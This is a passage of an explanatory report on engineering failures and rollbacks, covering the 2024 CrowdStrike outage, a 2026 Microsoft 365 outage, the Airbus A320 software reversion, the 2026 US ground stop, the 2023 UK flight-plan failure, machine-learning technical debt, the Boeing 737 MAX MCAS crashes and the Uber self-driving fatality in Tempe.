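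By 24 July, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was back to more than 97 percent of its level in the week before the update, and by 29 July to about 99 percent, according to the company's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Those figures include computers that never crashed, so they overstate the share of crashed computers that had been repaired. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected because they do not use the file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

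Some of the missing checks took little work to add. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike developed the check that compares the two field counts, and it was in production eight days later. The company also added the missing check to the interpreter and began testing every field with non-wildcard values. It introduced staged releases for channel files and gave customers more control over when they receive these files.

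### Microsoft 365 and a defect from July

Microsoft used a staged rollout for the change that took down its email service on 12 November 2026. Most affected users of Microsoft 365, its package of email and office software, could not reach their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reported that the outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, general practices and community health services, some of which cancelled operations or went back to paper records.

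The defect was in a fix for gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them to services such as Exchange Online, the email system. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* reported that the fix reached the whole world over several weeks from July and then ran for more than three months without any observed effect. Under certain loads it caused *lock contention*, in which a computer's processor cores wait for a shared piece of data because a lock lets only one core use it at a time.

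Extra cores can make this worse. Suppose each request holds the lock for 10 microseconds, so the server can process at most 100,000 requests a second, however many cores it has. If each core can take in 5,000 requests a second, a 16-core server takes in at most 80,000 and never reaches the limit, even in a test at full load. A 64-core server can take in 320,000. At that rate, requests pile up behind the lock until the server stops responding.

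Microsoft's load tests had focused on machines with fewer cores. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the contention used up both processor time and memory on the newer machines. The tests also had the wrong mix of traffic. ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft as blaming "the traffic mix and SKUs [hardware models] used in our labs".

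Two further conditions turned the defect into an outage. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, about 15 hours before users noticed anything, Microsoft routinely switched its chat and meeting service, Teams, from one gateway system to the other, which also carried Exchange Online. Nearly 14 percent of that gateway's capacity was offline. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) reported that this loss was harmless by itself because the network had spare capacity.

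Another invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose 100 servers are each 60 percent busy, and a defect appears once a server is more than 85 percent busy. Taking 14 servers offline raises the load on the rest to 70 percent. Adding enough Teams traffic to fill 15 servers, with all 100 running, raises the load to 75 percent. Together, the two changes raise it to 87 percent, which triggers the defect.

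When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic system sent its users to servers that were still working. This normally hides the failure from users, but here the working servers had the same defect and very little spare capacity. In the example, once ten more servers have failed, the other 76 are 99 percent busy and soon fail too. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reported that the actual collapse took less than two hours.

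The gateway consisted of thousands of capacity units grouped by region, according to NDTV Profit's *A Hidden Software Bug From July*. It had barriers that should have contained the damage, but a separate problem kept them from working. Two accounts describe the same mechanism but differ on the extent of the failure and the cause of the missing capacity. Business Standard, drawing on a summary by the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, reported that more than 80 percent of servers across the whole gateway were unresponsive. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which describes the company's final report, gives that figure for North America. It also attributes the missing 14 percent of capacity to maintenance, whereas Lamanna cited an unrelated issue from the day before.

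Redistributing users also misled the engineers. A server that takes over its neighbours' users appears to face a surge in demand, and Microsoft at first blamed "elevated load". Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* reported that the company later withdrew that diagnosis because overall traffic had not risen. Microsoft had recognised the real problem, the number of missing servers, by 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, according to El Cronista's timeline. The company ruled out a cyberattack and any involvement of AI tools.

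### Why staging misses a defect that needs rare load

Staging works for faults that appear quickly, like CrowdStrike's, and for rarer faults if each machine has its own chance of triggering them. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on a given pump on a given day. A ten-day stage with 100 pumps has about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, while one with 10,000 pumps will almost certainly reveal it.

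The Microsoft defect depended on the whole gateway having peak traffic, extra work from Teams and missing capacity at the same time. Installing the change on more servers does not make that combination more common. If it occurs on average once every 120 days (again an invented figure), the chance that it will occur during a three-week rollout is about 16 percent (1 − (119/120)²¹).

Even then, staff might have learned little from the early stages of the rollout. Most servers would still have been running the old code and could have taken over from the few that failed, and staff might have blamed the failures on bad hardware. The cascade became possible only after the defect had reached most of the servers. More than three months of clean service, though good evidence about ordinary days, was therefore weak evidence about how the system would behave on its worst day.

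A longer rollout would help a little, but it would also delay useful fixes. Engineers would do better to create the rare load on purpose in a test system, by removing some capacity from the newest servers, adding another service's traffic and increasing it until something breaks. They can't test every combination, so they also need to limit how far a failure can spread. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026), Microsoft plans smaller failure zones, divided gateway capacity and changes to how Teams traffic moves after a failure.

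### Rollback after three months

Changes get harder to roll back as they age. Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly remove the July defect because it was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update that returned the affected code to its earlier state. They then took servers out of service in groups, restarted each one from its failed state, applied the update, restarted it again and returned it to service.

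Returning servers often failed again immediately. In the earlier example, if only 20 of the 100 servers are running, the waiting work is nearly four times what they can handle, and a newly repaired server gets its full share at once. Mail servers elsewhere made this worse by repeatedly retrying undelivered messages. Microsoft therefore restored service gradually and extended the retry period for messages from 24 to 48 hours. El Cronista reported that it found no permanently lost business messages.

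The rollout system can also be faulty, as it was in an earlier Microsoft outage. In September 2020, Microsoft was updating Azure Active Directory, the service that checks users' identities when they sign in. According to TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*, changes normally passed through five groups of machines over several days, starting with one that held no customer data. Because of a latent defect, the deployment system sent this change to all five at once.

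ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* reported that engineers knew within five minutes that something was wrong. Automatic rollback failed because a defect had corrupted the deployment records it relied on, so the engineers spent the evening making the changes by hand. Staging relied on the same records, although it and rollback were meant to be separate protections. Microsoft repaired the defect and began practising rollbacks more often.

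### The Airbus A320 reversion

The reversion of Airbus's A320 family of airliners to earlier software in November 2025 is a better example of large-scale rollback. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from the pilots. According to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025), the descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. Airbus's preliminary assessment identified one of the elevator aileron computers, which help move the aircraft's control surfaces, as a possible contributor. The affected version of the computer, L104, appeared vulnerable to intense solar radiation.

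Radiation can flip individual bits in a computer's memory, which is usually considered a hardware problem. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list suggested that a flipped bit could more easily upset a condition tested by the new program than one tested by its predecessors. This was only a theoretical possibility, but EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, later attributed the vulnerability to a software update.

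On 28 November EASA ordered airlines to return affected computers to the previous version, L103+, before the aircraft's next flight. The order that replaced it, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), describes the worst case as an elevator movement that could overstress the aircraft's structure. Airlines could fly an aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a place where technicians could do the work.

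The A320 flight controls issue affected around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). The fix took at most a few hours on newer aircraft, and airlines could do it between flights, but older aircraft needed different hardware. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) allowed three hours of labour per aircraft. Flights were disrupted, but the fleet as a whole kept operating.

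This rollback was easier than the others for several reasons. Airlines already had experience with L103+, and approved copies of it existed. Technicians worked on parked aircraft, so the failure could not continue or spread in the meantime. They also did not need the faulty function to replace it, whereas a crashed Windows computer could not download its own fix. Reverting meant losing whatever improvement L104 had offered. It is less certain how much danger the reversion removed, since the July 2026 order still cites only one event and calls the computer's malfunction a possible contributing factor.

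| Case | What changed | Missing check | What spread the failure | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | New router code on seven of eight servers; a reused flag | Second person to check the installation; retest of Power Peg | No automatic limit on orders; removal of the good code | Knight stopped sending orders after about 45 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A file of search patterns | A test with a real value in field 21 | Release to all customers at once | Withdrawal of the file, then repair of crashed machines |
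| Microsoft 365, 2026 | A fix for gateway servers | Load tests with realistic traffic on newer hardware | Redirection of users to servers with the same defect | An update restoring the old code, applied in groups |
| Airbus A320, 2025 | Flight-control computer version L104 | EASA's order does not identify one | The same version on many aircraft, though EASA cites one event | Return to L103+ before the next flight |

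### Releasing a new version of a learned model

A trained model is distributed as a file of parameters, which can change every decision a system makes even if it contains no instructions. A company that releases code in stages but data immediately could treat this file as data and send it to every customer at once, as CrowdStrike did with its patterns.

A mismatch between the model and the software around it may also be harder to notice. Suppose engineers retrain the dose classifier to use a patient's kidney function, but the pumps in one hospital do not supply that value. If the software enters zero instead, the classifier will still label each order "correct" or "mistaken", and nothing will crash. Before widening the release, the hospital would need to run the old and new versions on the same orders and have pharmacists examine those the two versions label differently.

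Rollback can be fairly easy if engineers have kept the old parameters, because they can restore the earlier model exactly without knowing which parameter caused the trouble. But they also have to restore the code that prepares the model's inputs. If the new release records weight in grams and the old model expects kilograms, restoring the model alone would cause it to misread the weights, much as Knight's old code misread the reused flag.

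## Investigations of old systems that newer ones depend on

Keeping an old version makes rollback possible, but many organisations run old equipment because they have not managed to replace it. An air traffic network operates around the clock, so engineers can't switch it off for a month while they install another. The replacement also lacks the old equipment's decades of use with real traffic. But keeping the old equipment is also risky, because spare parts run out, the engineers who understood it retire, and phone companies stop supporting the lines it uses.

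Replacing an old system piece by piece means running untested mixtures of old and new parts until the work is finished, as Knight Capital did with its eight servers. The old and new parts also need a translator between them, and both air traffic failures described here began at one.

### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, depends on a communications network that the contractor L3Harris owns and has operated since 2002. Much of it still uses time-division multiplexing, which gives each connection a fixed, repeating slice of time on a shared line. Newer networks break data into addressed packets instead. Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that the FAA's chief, Bryan Bedford, put the cost of maintaining the old network at a billion dollars a year.

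On Friday 13 November 2026, an L3Harris technician was working at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He was moving its connection from copper to fibre-optic cable because the copper line was due for retirement, according to MeriTalk. The job included installing a device from Juniper Networks, a company owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), that lets older equipment communicate with the packet network. Bedford described what happened in testimony to Congress on 1 December, which WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* and WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* both reported:

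1. On 21 October the technician tried to install the device, failed and suspended the work.
2. On 13 November he tried again. The main fibre line had a fault that he did not know about, and it prevented the device from configuring itself properly.
3. He eventually "forced it through".
4. This set off a cascade on the backup copper line, and a flood of signalling messages spread across the network.
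5. The flood overwhelmed older routers elsewhere, the devices that directed controllers' radio and radar signals from one line to another.

The FAA measured about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second, which a modern network would easily handle. *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the routers that struggled were Cisco models made in 2001, which the FAA said it should have replaced in 2006. Transportation secretary Sean Duffy said that the newer routers stayed up (Burke, 2026, *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*). The flood of connection attempts therefore seems to have started in new equipment and disrupted the older routers.

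Controllers at Indianapolis Center were the first to have trouble reaching flight crews, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday*. The network instability reached 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and at times it affected both their primary and backup lines. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time the FAA stopped departures nationwide, which its *Nationwide Ground Stop* described as a precaution. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were already in the air. Controllers landed them safely using some radio frequencies and radar feeds that had kept working throughout, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*.

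L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking two sites, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. As a precaution, technicians also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., after the longest nationwide ground stop since September 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day but cautioned that the ground stop did not cause all of them. The Korea Times reported more than 18,000 cancelled flights, whereas The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* reported 18,000 disrupted flights, so the 18,000 figure probably includes delays.

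### Competing explanations of the flood

On 30 November, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, "compounded" by a recent change from copper to fibre. It said it had asked the router manufacturer to modify its software, but did not name the manufacturer. HPE said that nobody had asked it for an update and that its device had worked as configured. The manufacturer is therefore most likely Cisco, which has not commented.

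HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, said the device had multicasting switched on, although this use did not require it (Burke, 2026, *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked 'As Configured'*). Multicasting sends one message to many recipients at once.

The day after Bedford's testimony, Duffy told a Senate panel that L3Harris had misconfigured the device and created a "loop of data", according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. He said the equipment itself was not defective.

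| Who | Explanation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bedford, FAA | A forced installation on a faulty fibre line exposed a flaw in the network's design | Why Amarillo also flooded the network |
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible | Which two, and why the trouble had not appeared earlier |
| Neri, HPE | The installer left an unnecessary feature on | Why the same feature had apparently caused no trouble at other sites |
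| Duffy | L3Harris misconfigured the device | Whether its settings differed from those at other sites |

These explanations can all be partly true. Bedford, who called his analysis preliminary, said that three elements had to combine at exactly the same time, and a loop needs both a device that sends messages and others that forward them. But each party has an interest in its own explanation. L3Harris has a contract worth up to $3.5 billion to upgrade the network, HPE wants to sell more devices, and Duffy is asking Congress for $50 billion, part of it for a network that L3Harris would not own. Duffy and L3Harris also disagree about whether the company handed over its logs, and Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate.

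The events at the Amarillo site are the hardest to explain. L3Harris had replaced the router there about three weeks earlier, and it apparently caused no trouble until the work at El Dorado. A bad fibre line in Arkansas does not by itself explain why a device in Texas began sending messages at a high rate. Devices repeating each other's messages in a loop might explain it, though no official has confirmed this.

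Officials have also not explained why 68 earlier installations of the same device went well. AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reported that Senator Maria Cantwell asked Duffy about this, and he answered that the vendor had made a configuration error. That does not fully explain the difference, because the FAA switched off the broadcasting function on about 60 other devices, and it had presumably been on at many of those sites without causing trouble. The difference at El Dorado may have been the faulty fibre line.

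Those 68 successes were weaker evidence than they seemed. The new Juniper device had a far shorter record than the overall move from copper to fibre, in which L3Harris pointed to thousands of sites it had already moved and Bedford gave a figure of 3,700 conversions completed and 1,500 to go. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Democrats Demand Clear & Fact-Based Answers From DOT, FAA* (2026), L3Harris planned to convert more than 3,600 routers, had installed 400 of the new devices and had 69 in operation. If each installation had a 1 in 100 chance of setting off a flood, 68 in a row would still go well about half the time, and converting all 3,600 would cause about 36 floods.

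Duffy also had to explain why the technician was doing this work on a busy Friday afternoon. The FAA usually schedules maintenance at night for major facilities and during the day for remote ones. Duffy said his department had regarded El Dorado as a remote site with little or no effect on the national airspace. In fact, the site's equipment could send messages across the whole network. Duffy's answer explains why the work was done during the day, but not who approved it that day or whether that person knew the first attempt had failed.

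*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that an earlier FAA outage, in 2009, delayed 820 flights. The inspector general traced it to a router that a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, had misconfigured. The FAA then adopted procedures to protect the network when engineers change it, but Bedford told Congress that he did not think the procedures had been effective.

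### The UK flight plan of 28 August 2023

The cause of the UK's air traffic failure on 28 August 2023 is much better established. An independent panel reviewed the failure for the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator, and published its final report in 2024. The failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers.

NATS, the company that runs most UK air traffic control, receives flight plans from a European centre. A program introduced in 2018 picks out the UK part of each route and converts it to a format that NATS's much older flight data system can use. At 8:32 that morning the program received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It contained two versions of the route, the one the airline had filed and a longer one to which the European centre had added intermediate waypoints, the named positions along a route. NATS's own preliminary report (2023) explained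 what the program did next:

1. It used the longer version to find where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace.
2. It looked for the entry point in the filed version and found it.
3. It looked for the exit point there too. The filed version did not include it, which the rules allow, so the program tried the waypoints beyond it in turn.
4. One of these was Deauville in northern France, whose code is DVL. The program found "DVL" in the filed version, but there it meant Devils Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.
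5. The aircraft would pass Devils Lake long before it reached Britain, so the exit came before the entry. The program could not extract a UK section from that and shut down to avoid sending controllers unsafe data.

The backup then received the same plan, ran the same code and shut down, so the primary and backup were both down within about 20 seconds. The backup guidance unit on Ariane 5 had failed for the same reason. In both cases, the designers had made the program stop whenever it met something it could not handle. Refusing to process one flight plan is safe, but shutting down stopped the system from processing any of the country's flight plans. If the program had set the unusual plan aside for a person to read, only one flight would have been affected.

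The program had processed more than 15 million flight plans before this combination first occurred. Duplicate waypoint names were a known problem in aviation, and this flight plan followed the rules. A test with two waypoints of the same name on one route, one of them just outside the UK, would have exposed the fault.

NATS had about four hours of flight data stored, which gave it some time to fix the program before flights were affected, but it spent much of that time trying to restart the program. The review found that the on-call engineer with deeper knowledge of the system was at home and took about an hour and a half to reach the site after remote attempts failed. Staff waited more than four hours before asking for help from the manufacturer, Frequentis, whose engineers could read the detailed logs and identify the flight plan that had caused the failure. Meanwhile, controllers' assistants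 could enter only a small fraction of the usual number of plans by hand, so NATS had to restrict traffic.

Restarting is a sensible first response to a random fault, but here the same plan was still waiting in the queue after each restart. Only someone who knew how the program read its messages was likely to suspect that a single plan was the cause, which is why escalation matters.

### More flaws to fix and less time to test

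Old software also needs repairs, and the number needed grew quickly in 2026. AI models now find security flaws far faster than people did. Installing a fix immediately closes the flaw but may break the system. Testing the fix first reduces that risk but leaves the flaw open for longer, and attackers may already be using it.

Suppose attackers have a 0.1 percent chance per day of exploiting a flaw, and testing the fix takes ten days. Waiting then adds about a 1 percent risk of a successful attack. If testing reduces the chance that the fix will break the system from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and the two outcomes are equally harmful, the owner should test first. If the daily chance of exploitation triples, the owner should install the fix immediately. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, and they are harder to estimate for an old system because fewer people can predict what a fix will disrupt.

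The published counts suggest a large increase. A commentary in Observer reported that Microsoft's November 2026 security release addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, up from 63 a year earlier. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* put the October release at about 1,400, up from about 170. Both sets of figures are second-hand, and Microsoft's own release notes would be a better source for an exact count. The size of the increase also depends heavily on the month. October's total was about eight times the previous year's and November's was nearly twenty times, even though the 2026 total fell between the two months.

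More fixes mean more chances for one to go wrong. If each fix had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a particular system, 63 fixes would carry about a 6 percent chance of at least one breakdown, and 1,235 would carry about a 71 percent chance. The actual risk to a system would be lower because no system needs every fix Microsoft publishes, but the system's staff still have to work out which ones apply.

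Several large organisations had outages in the same week as the FAA, and commentators linked them to this flood of fixes. The evidence for the link is uneven. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the 17 November outage of the National Security Agency's classified network to a software patch. His statement did not identify the patch or explain how it caused the failure. He also said more generally that institutions were patching and upgrading old systems and that some were not coming back as expected.

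The FAA's failure fits the general remark about upgrades, but L3Harris was replacing a copper line, and none of the official accounts mentions a security fix. Microsoft traced its outage that week to a defect in a fix from July, which does not establish that an AI tool had found the original flaw or that anyone had rushed the repair. Entrepreneur's claim that AI is "to blame" for the outages therefore goes well beyond the documented causes. The Observer commentary is more careful. Its author believes pressure on technical staff contributed to some of the outages but acknowledges having no inside knowledge of any of them.

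His practical advice does not depend on that guess. He recommends that companies rank their systems by how badly an outage or a break-in would hurt, so that a payments platform and an internal reporting tool have different patching deadlines, and that a named senior person approve the order of the fixes. At El Dorado, ranking the equipment by what it could affect rather than where it was might have moved the work to the middle of the night.

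### Data and models that nobody owns

Learned systems also acquire legacy dependencies, which are often harder to notice than old hardware. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), the classic description of the problem by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argues that a model depends on its data as much as a program depends on other code, but that engineers have far fewer tools for tracking data dependencies. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, will usually report an error if a function has disappeared, but there is no comparable warning when the meaning of a column of data changes.

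One of their examples is an input that has always been slightly wrong. Suppose the scales on a hospital ward have read 2 kilograms too heavy for years, and engineers train the dose classifier on those weights, so it learns to compensate for the error. A technician who probably doesn't know the classifier exists then repairs the scales. Every patient's recorded weight drops by 2 kilograms, and the classifier may start to flag correct doses even though its input data is now more accurate.

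A company that changes its product numbering scheme may give a model both the old and new numbers for a while to ease the transition. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for older products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that supplies them because the company no longer officially uses them. A hospital that changed its drug codes could break its classifier in the same way.

Other people and systems can also depend on a model's output without its engineers knowing. Sculley and colleagues called these users "undeclared consumers". For example, a pharmacy might use the classifier's warnings to decide which drugs to stock, and an adjustment meant to reduce false alarms would then change the pharmacy's orders. The same paper cited Knight Capital's loss as an example of the danger of leaving obsolete code paths in place. It draws on the researchers' experience at Google and does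 not measure how often such dependencies cause failures, so it is better evidence of how they arise than of how common they are.

Old labels present a similar problem. If the recommended dose of a drug falls, a pharmacist can change one number in a written table the same day. The classifier's training data may still contain thousands of orders that pharmacists correctly labelled as safe under the earlier advice. If engineers retrain the classifier on all of this data, it will learn the outdated dose again. To avoid this, they need to know when each label was made and under which guideline, but many datasets record neither.

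Many developers now start from a model that somebody else trained and adapt it with a smaller set of data, so they inherit choices they did not make. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg traced which models descended from which among 1.86 million on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and compared their published descriptions. Adapted models tended to have shorter descriptions than the models they came from, and those descriptions relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences often changed too, sometimes in breach of the original model's terms.

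Most of those models probably do nothing safety-critical, and a short description does not make a model dangerous. But a hospital that adopts a model several steps down such a chain may be unable to find out what data the first model was trained on. If the first model's training data had a gap, every model derived from it could inherit the resulting weakness, including two that the hospital had bought from different suppliers so that it could check one against the other.

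Engineers can reduce some of these dependencies. Sculley and colleagues recommended retraining a model without each input in turn and removing the inputs that make little difference. The hospital can also make someone responsible for each remaining input and require them to warn the classifier's engineers before changing it. The hospital has less control over an upstream model that it reaches over the internet. If the supplier withdraws that model, the hospital will have to move to another by a date it did not choose, as L3Harris did with the copper line at El Dorado.

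## Investigations where people were expected to catch the machine's errors

A person expected to intervene when a machine fails needs information that something is wrong, time to respond, the skill to choose the right response, and the authority to carry it out. Human oversight failed in different ways in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving test car, and the prosecution of hundreds of British postmasters.

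### One sensor and a system nobody had described

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another MAX 8, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

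Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer. Boeing added it because, with its new engines, the 737 MAX did not handle as the rules required when the nose was high. MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large.

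The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor was faulty, according to Indonesian investigator KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated it. Because of the faulty sensor, MCAS pushed the nose down during an ordinary climb.

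Pilots could turn the stabiliser back with a switch on the control column. But using the switch also reset MCAS, which waited five seconds and pushed again if the sensor still read too high. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues. Suppose each push turns the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot takes back 1.5 degrees before releasing the switch. After three pushes and three corrections, the stabiliser is 3 degrees out of position. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who used the switch more briefly, and the aircraft dived.

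Neither pilot had been told that MCAS existed. Boeing had removed it from the draft flight crew manual during certification, so the FAA board responsible for pilot training did not fully understand it. These findings come from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel also found that information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds without consistently updating the safety analysis.

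Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) say in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, that as part of its case for MCAS, Boeing argued to regulators that the system's success on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. The version on the MAX had key differences. Boeing's argument resembles the one engineers made for Ariane 4's guidance software, but on the MAX there was the added problem that pilots were the last protection if the argument proved wrong.

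### The four-second assumption

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a false MCAS command. MCAS turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move 1.08 degrees in that time, which a pilot could easily overcome. Without pilot intervention, a single MCAS command could last about nine seconds and move it 2.5 degrees.

The four-second reaction time came from FAA guidance for test flights. Under that guidance, a test pilot often had one second to recognise a malfunction and then waited three more before acting. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat the four seconds as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would react. But an airline pilot on a routine flight does not expect a malfunction, unlike a test pilot, who knows which one is coming and what to do about it.

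The panel found no studies supporting the figures. The three-second allowance dated from decades earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found that they took substantially longer to respond, even to events they expected. On the accident flights, the bad sensor also set off other warnings, including a vibrating control column that signals a stall, so the crews had several apparent problems to sort out at once.

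Another number in the analysis made the risk look smaller. Boeing had classed a false MCAS command as "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than 1 in 10 million. To reach that figure, Boeing multiplied the probability of the system failing by the probability, 1 in 1,000, that the aircraft would be in certain unusual flight conditions, so a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 was enough. The panel did not consider this a standard method. It is hard to defend in hindsight, because a false sensor reading could trigger MCAS in normal flight, as it did in both crashes.

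The Ethiopian crew knew more than the Lion Air crew because, nine days after the first crash, the FAA had ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for a stabiliser that moves on its own. Pilots were to switch off the electric motor that turned it and use a hand wheel instead. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report in 2019 showed that the crew switched off the motor. By then the stabiliser was well out of position, and the engines were still at take-off power, so the aircraft was gaining speed.

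Both made the wheel harder to turn, and the pilots could not move it enough. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The procedure worked best if pilots used the electric switch to correct the stabiliser before cutting the power. A few seconds' delay, or taking the right steps in the wrong order, could leave them without a way to recover. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended testing what happens when pilots do not respond as the designers assume, which would have directly checked the analysis.

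### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

The other two cases did not involve a struggle for control. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo sport utility vehicle fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The driver had the controls within reach but was not watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the vehicle's records.

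The system used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately still and along the left lane |
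| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from the usual goal of that kind of object, such as following a lane. Whenever the software relabelled an object, it discarded the object's past positions. The woman had been walking steadily towards the car's lane, but after each change of label the software treated her as a new object.

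Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but held off braking or swerving for one second while it checked the hazard. Engineers had added this delay, called "action suppression", because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The driver was supposed to take over if the hazard was real, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned to slow the car gradually, because its designers had ruled out hard braking when it would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

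### The wrong label and the rules around it

The wrong labels were a perception failure in recognising a person from sensor data, a task engineers typically give to a learned component. The woman was in an unusual place for a pedestrian, with a bicycle beside her, at night. More and better training data can reduce such errors, but engineers cannot expect to eliminate them. The NTSB considered misclassification a foreseeable limitation of an experimental system and criticised Uber for not managing the risk.

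The rest of the failure came from decisions that engineers could have read and changed:

- The software discarded an object's past positions when its label changed.
- It did not give pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, though Uber trained its drivers to watch for people doing exactly that.
- It treated unknown objects as stationary.
- It waited one second in an emergency and would not brake hard merely to reduce the force of a crash.
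- It limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up.
- Uber switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its system was driving.

The first decision, to discard the object's earlier positions, made the wrong labels much more dangerous. A program can detect that an object has been moving into the road for three seconds without labeling it correctly. Keeping the earlier positions might have been enough to predict a collision, even with every label wrong.

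The limit on how quickly braking could increase may have mattered more than the one-second delay. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's data, the car was about 73 feet from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. Deceleration could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. If braking had started immediately under that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the limit to 20, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph if the maximum braking force had stayed the same.

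Volvo's system could brake harder than Uber's. In the company's simulations, it began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's system recognised the danger. It avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the others. Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre that re-enacted the crash with a dummy also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

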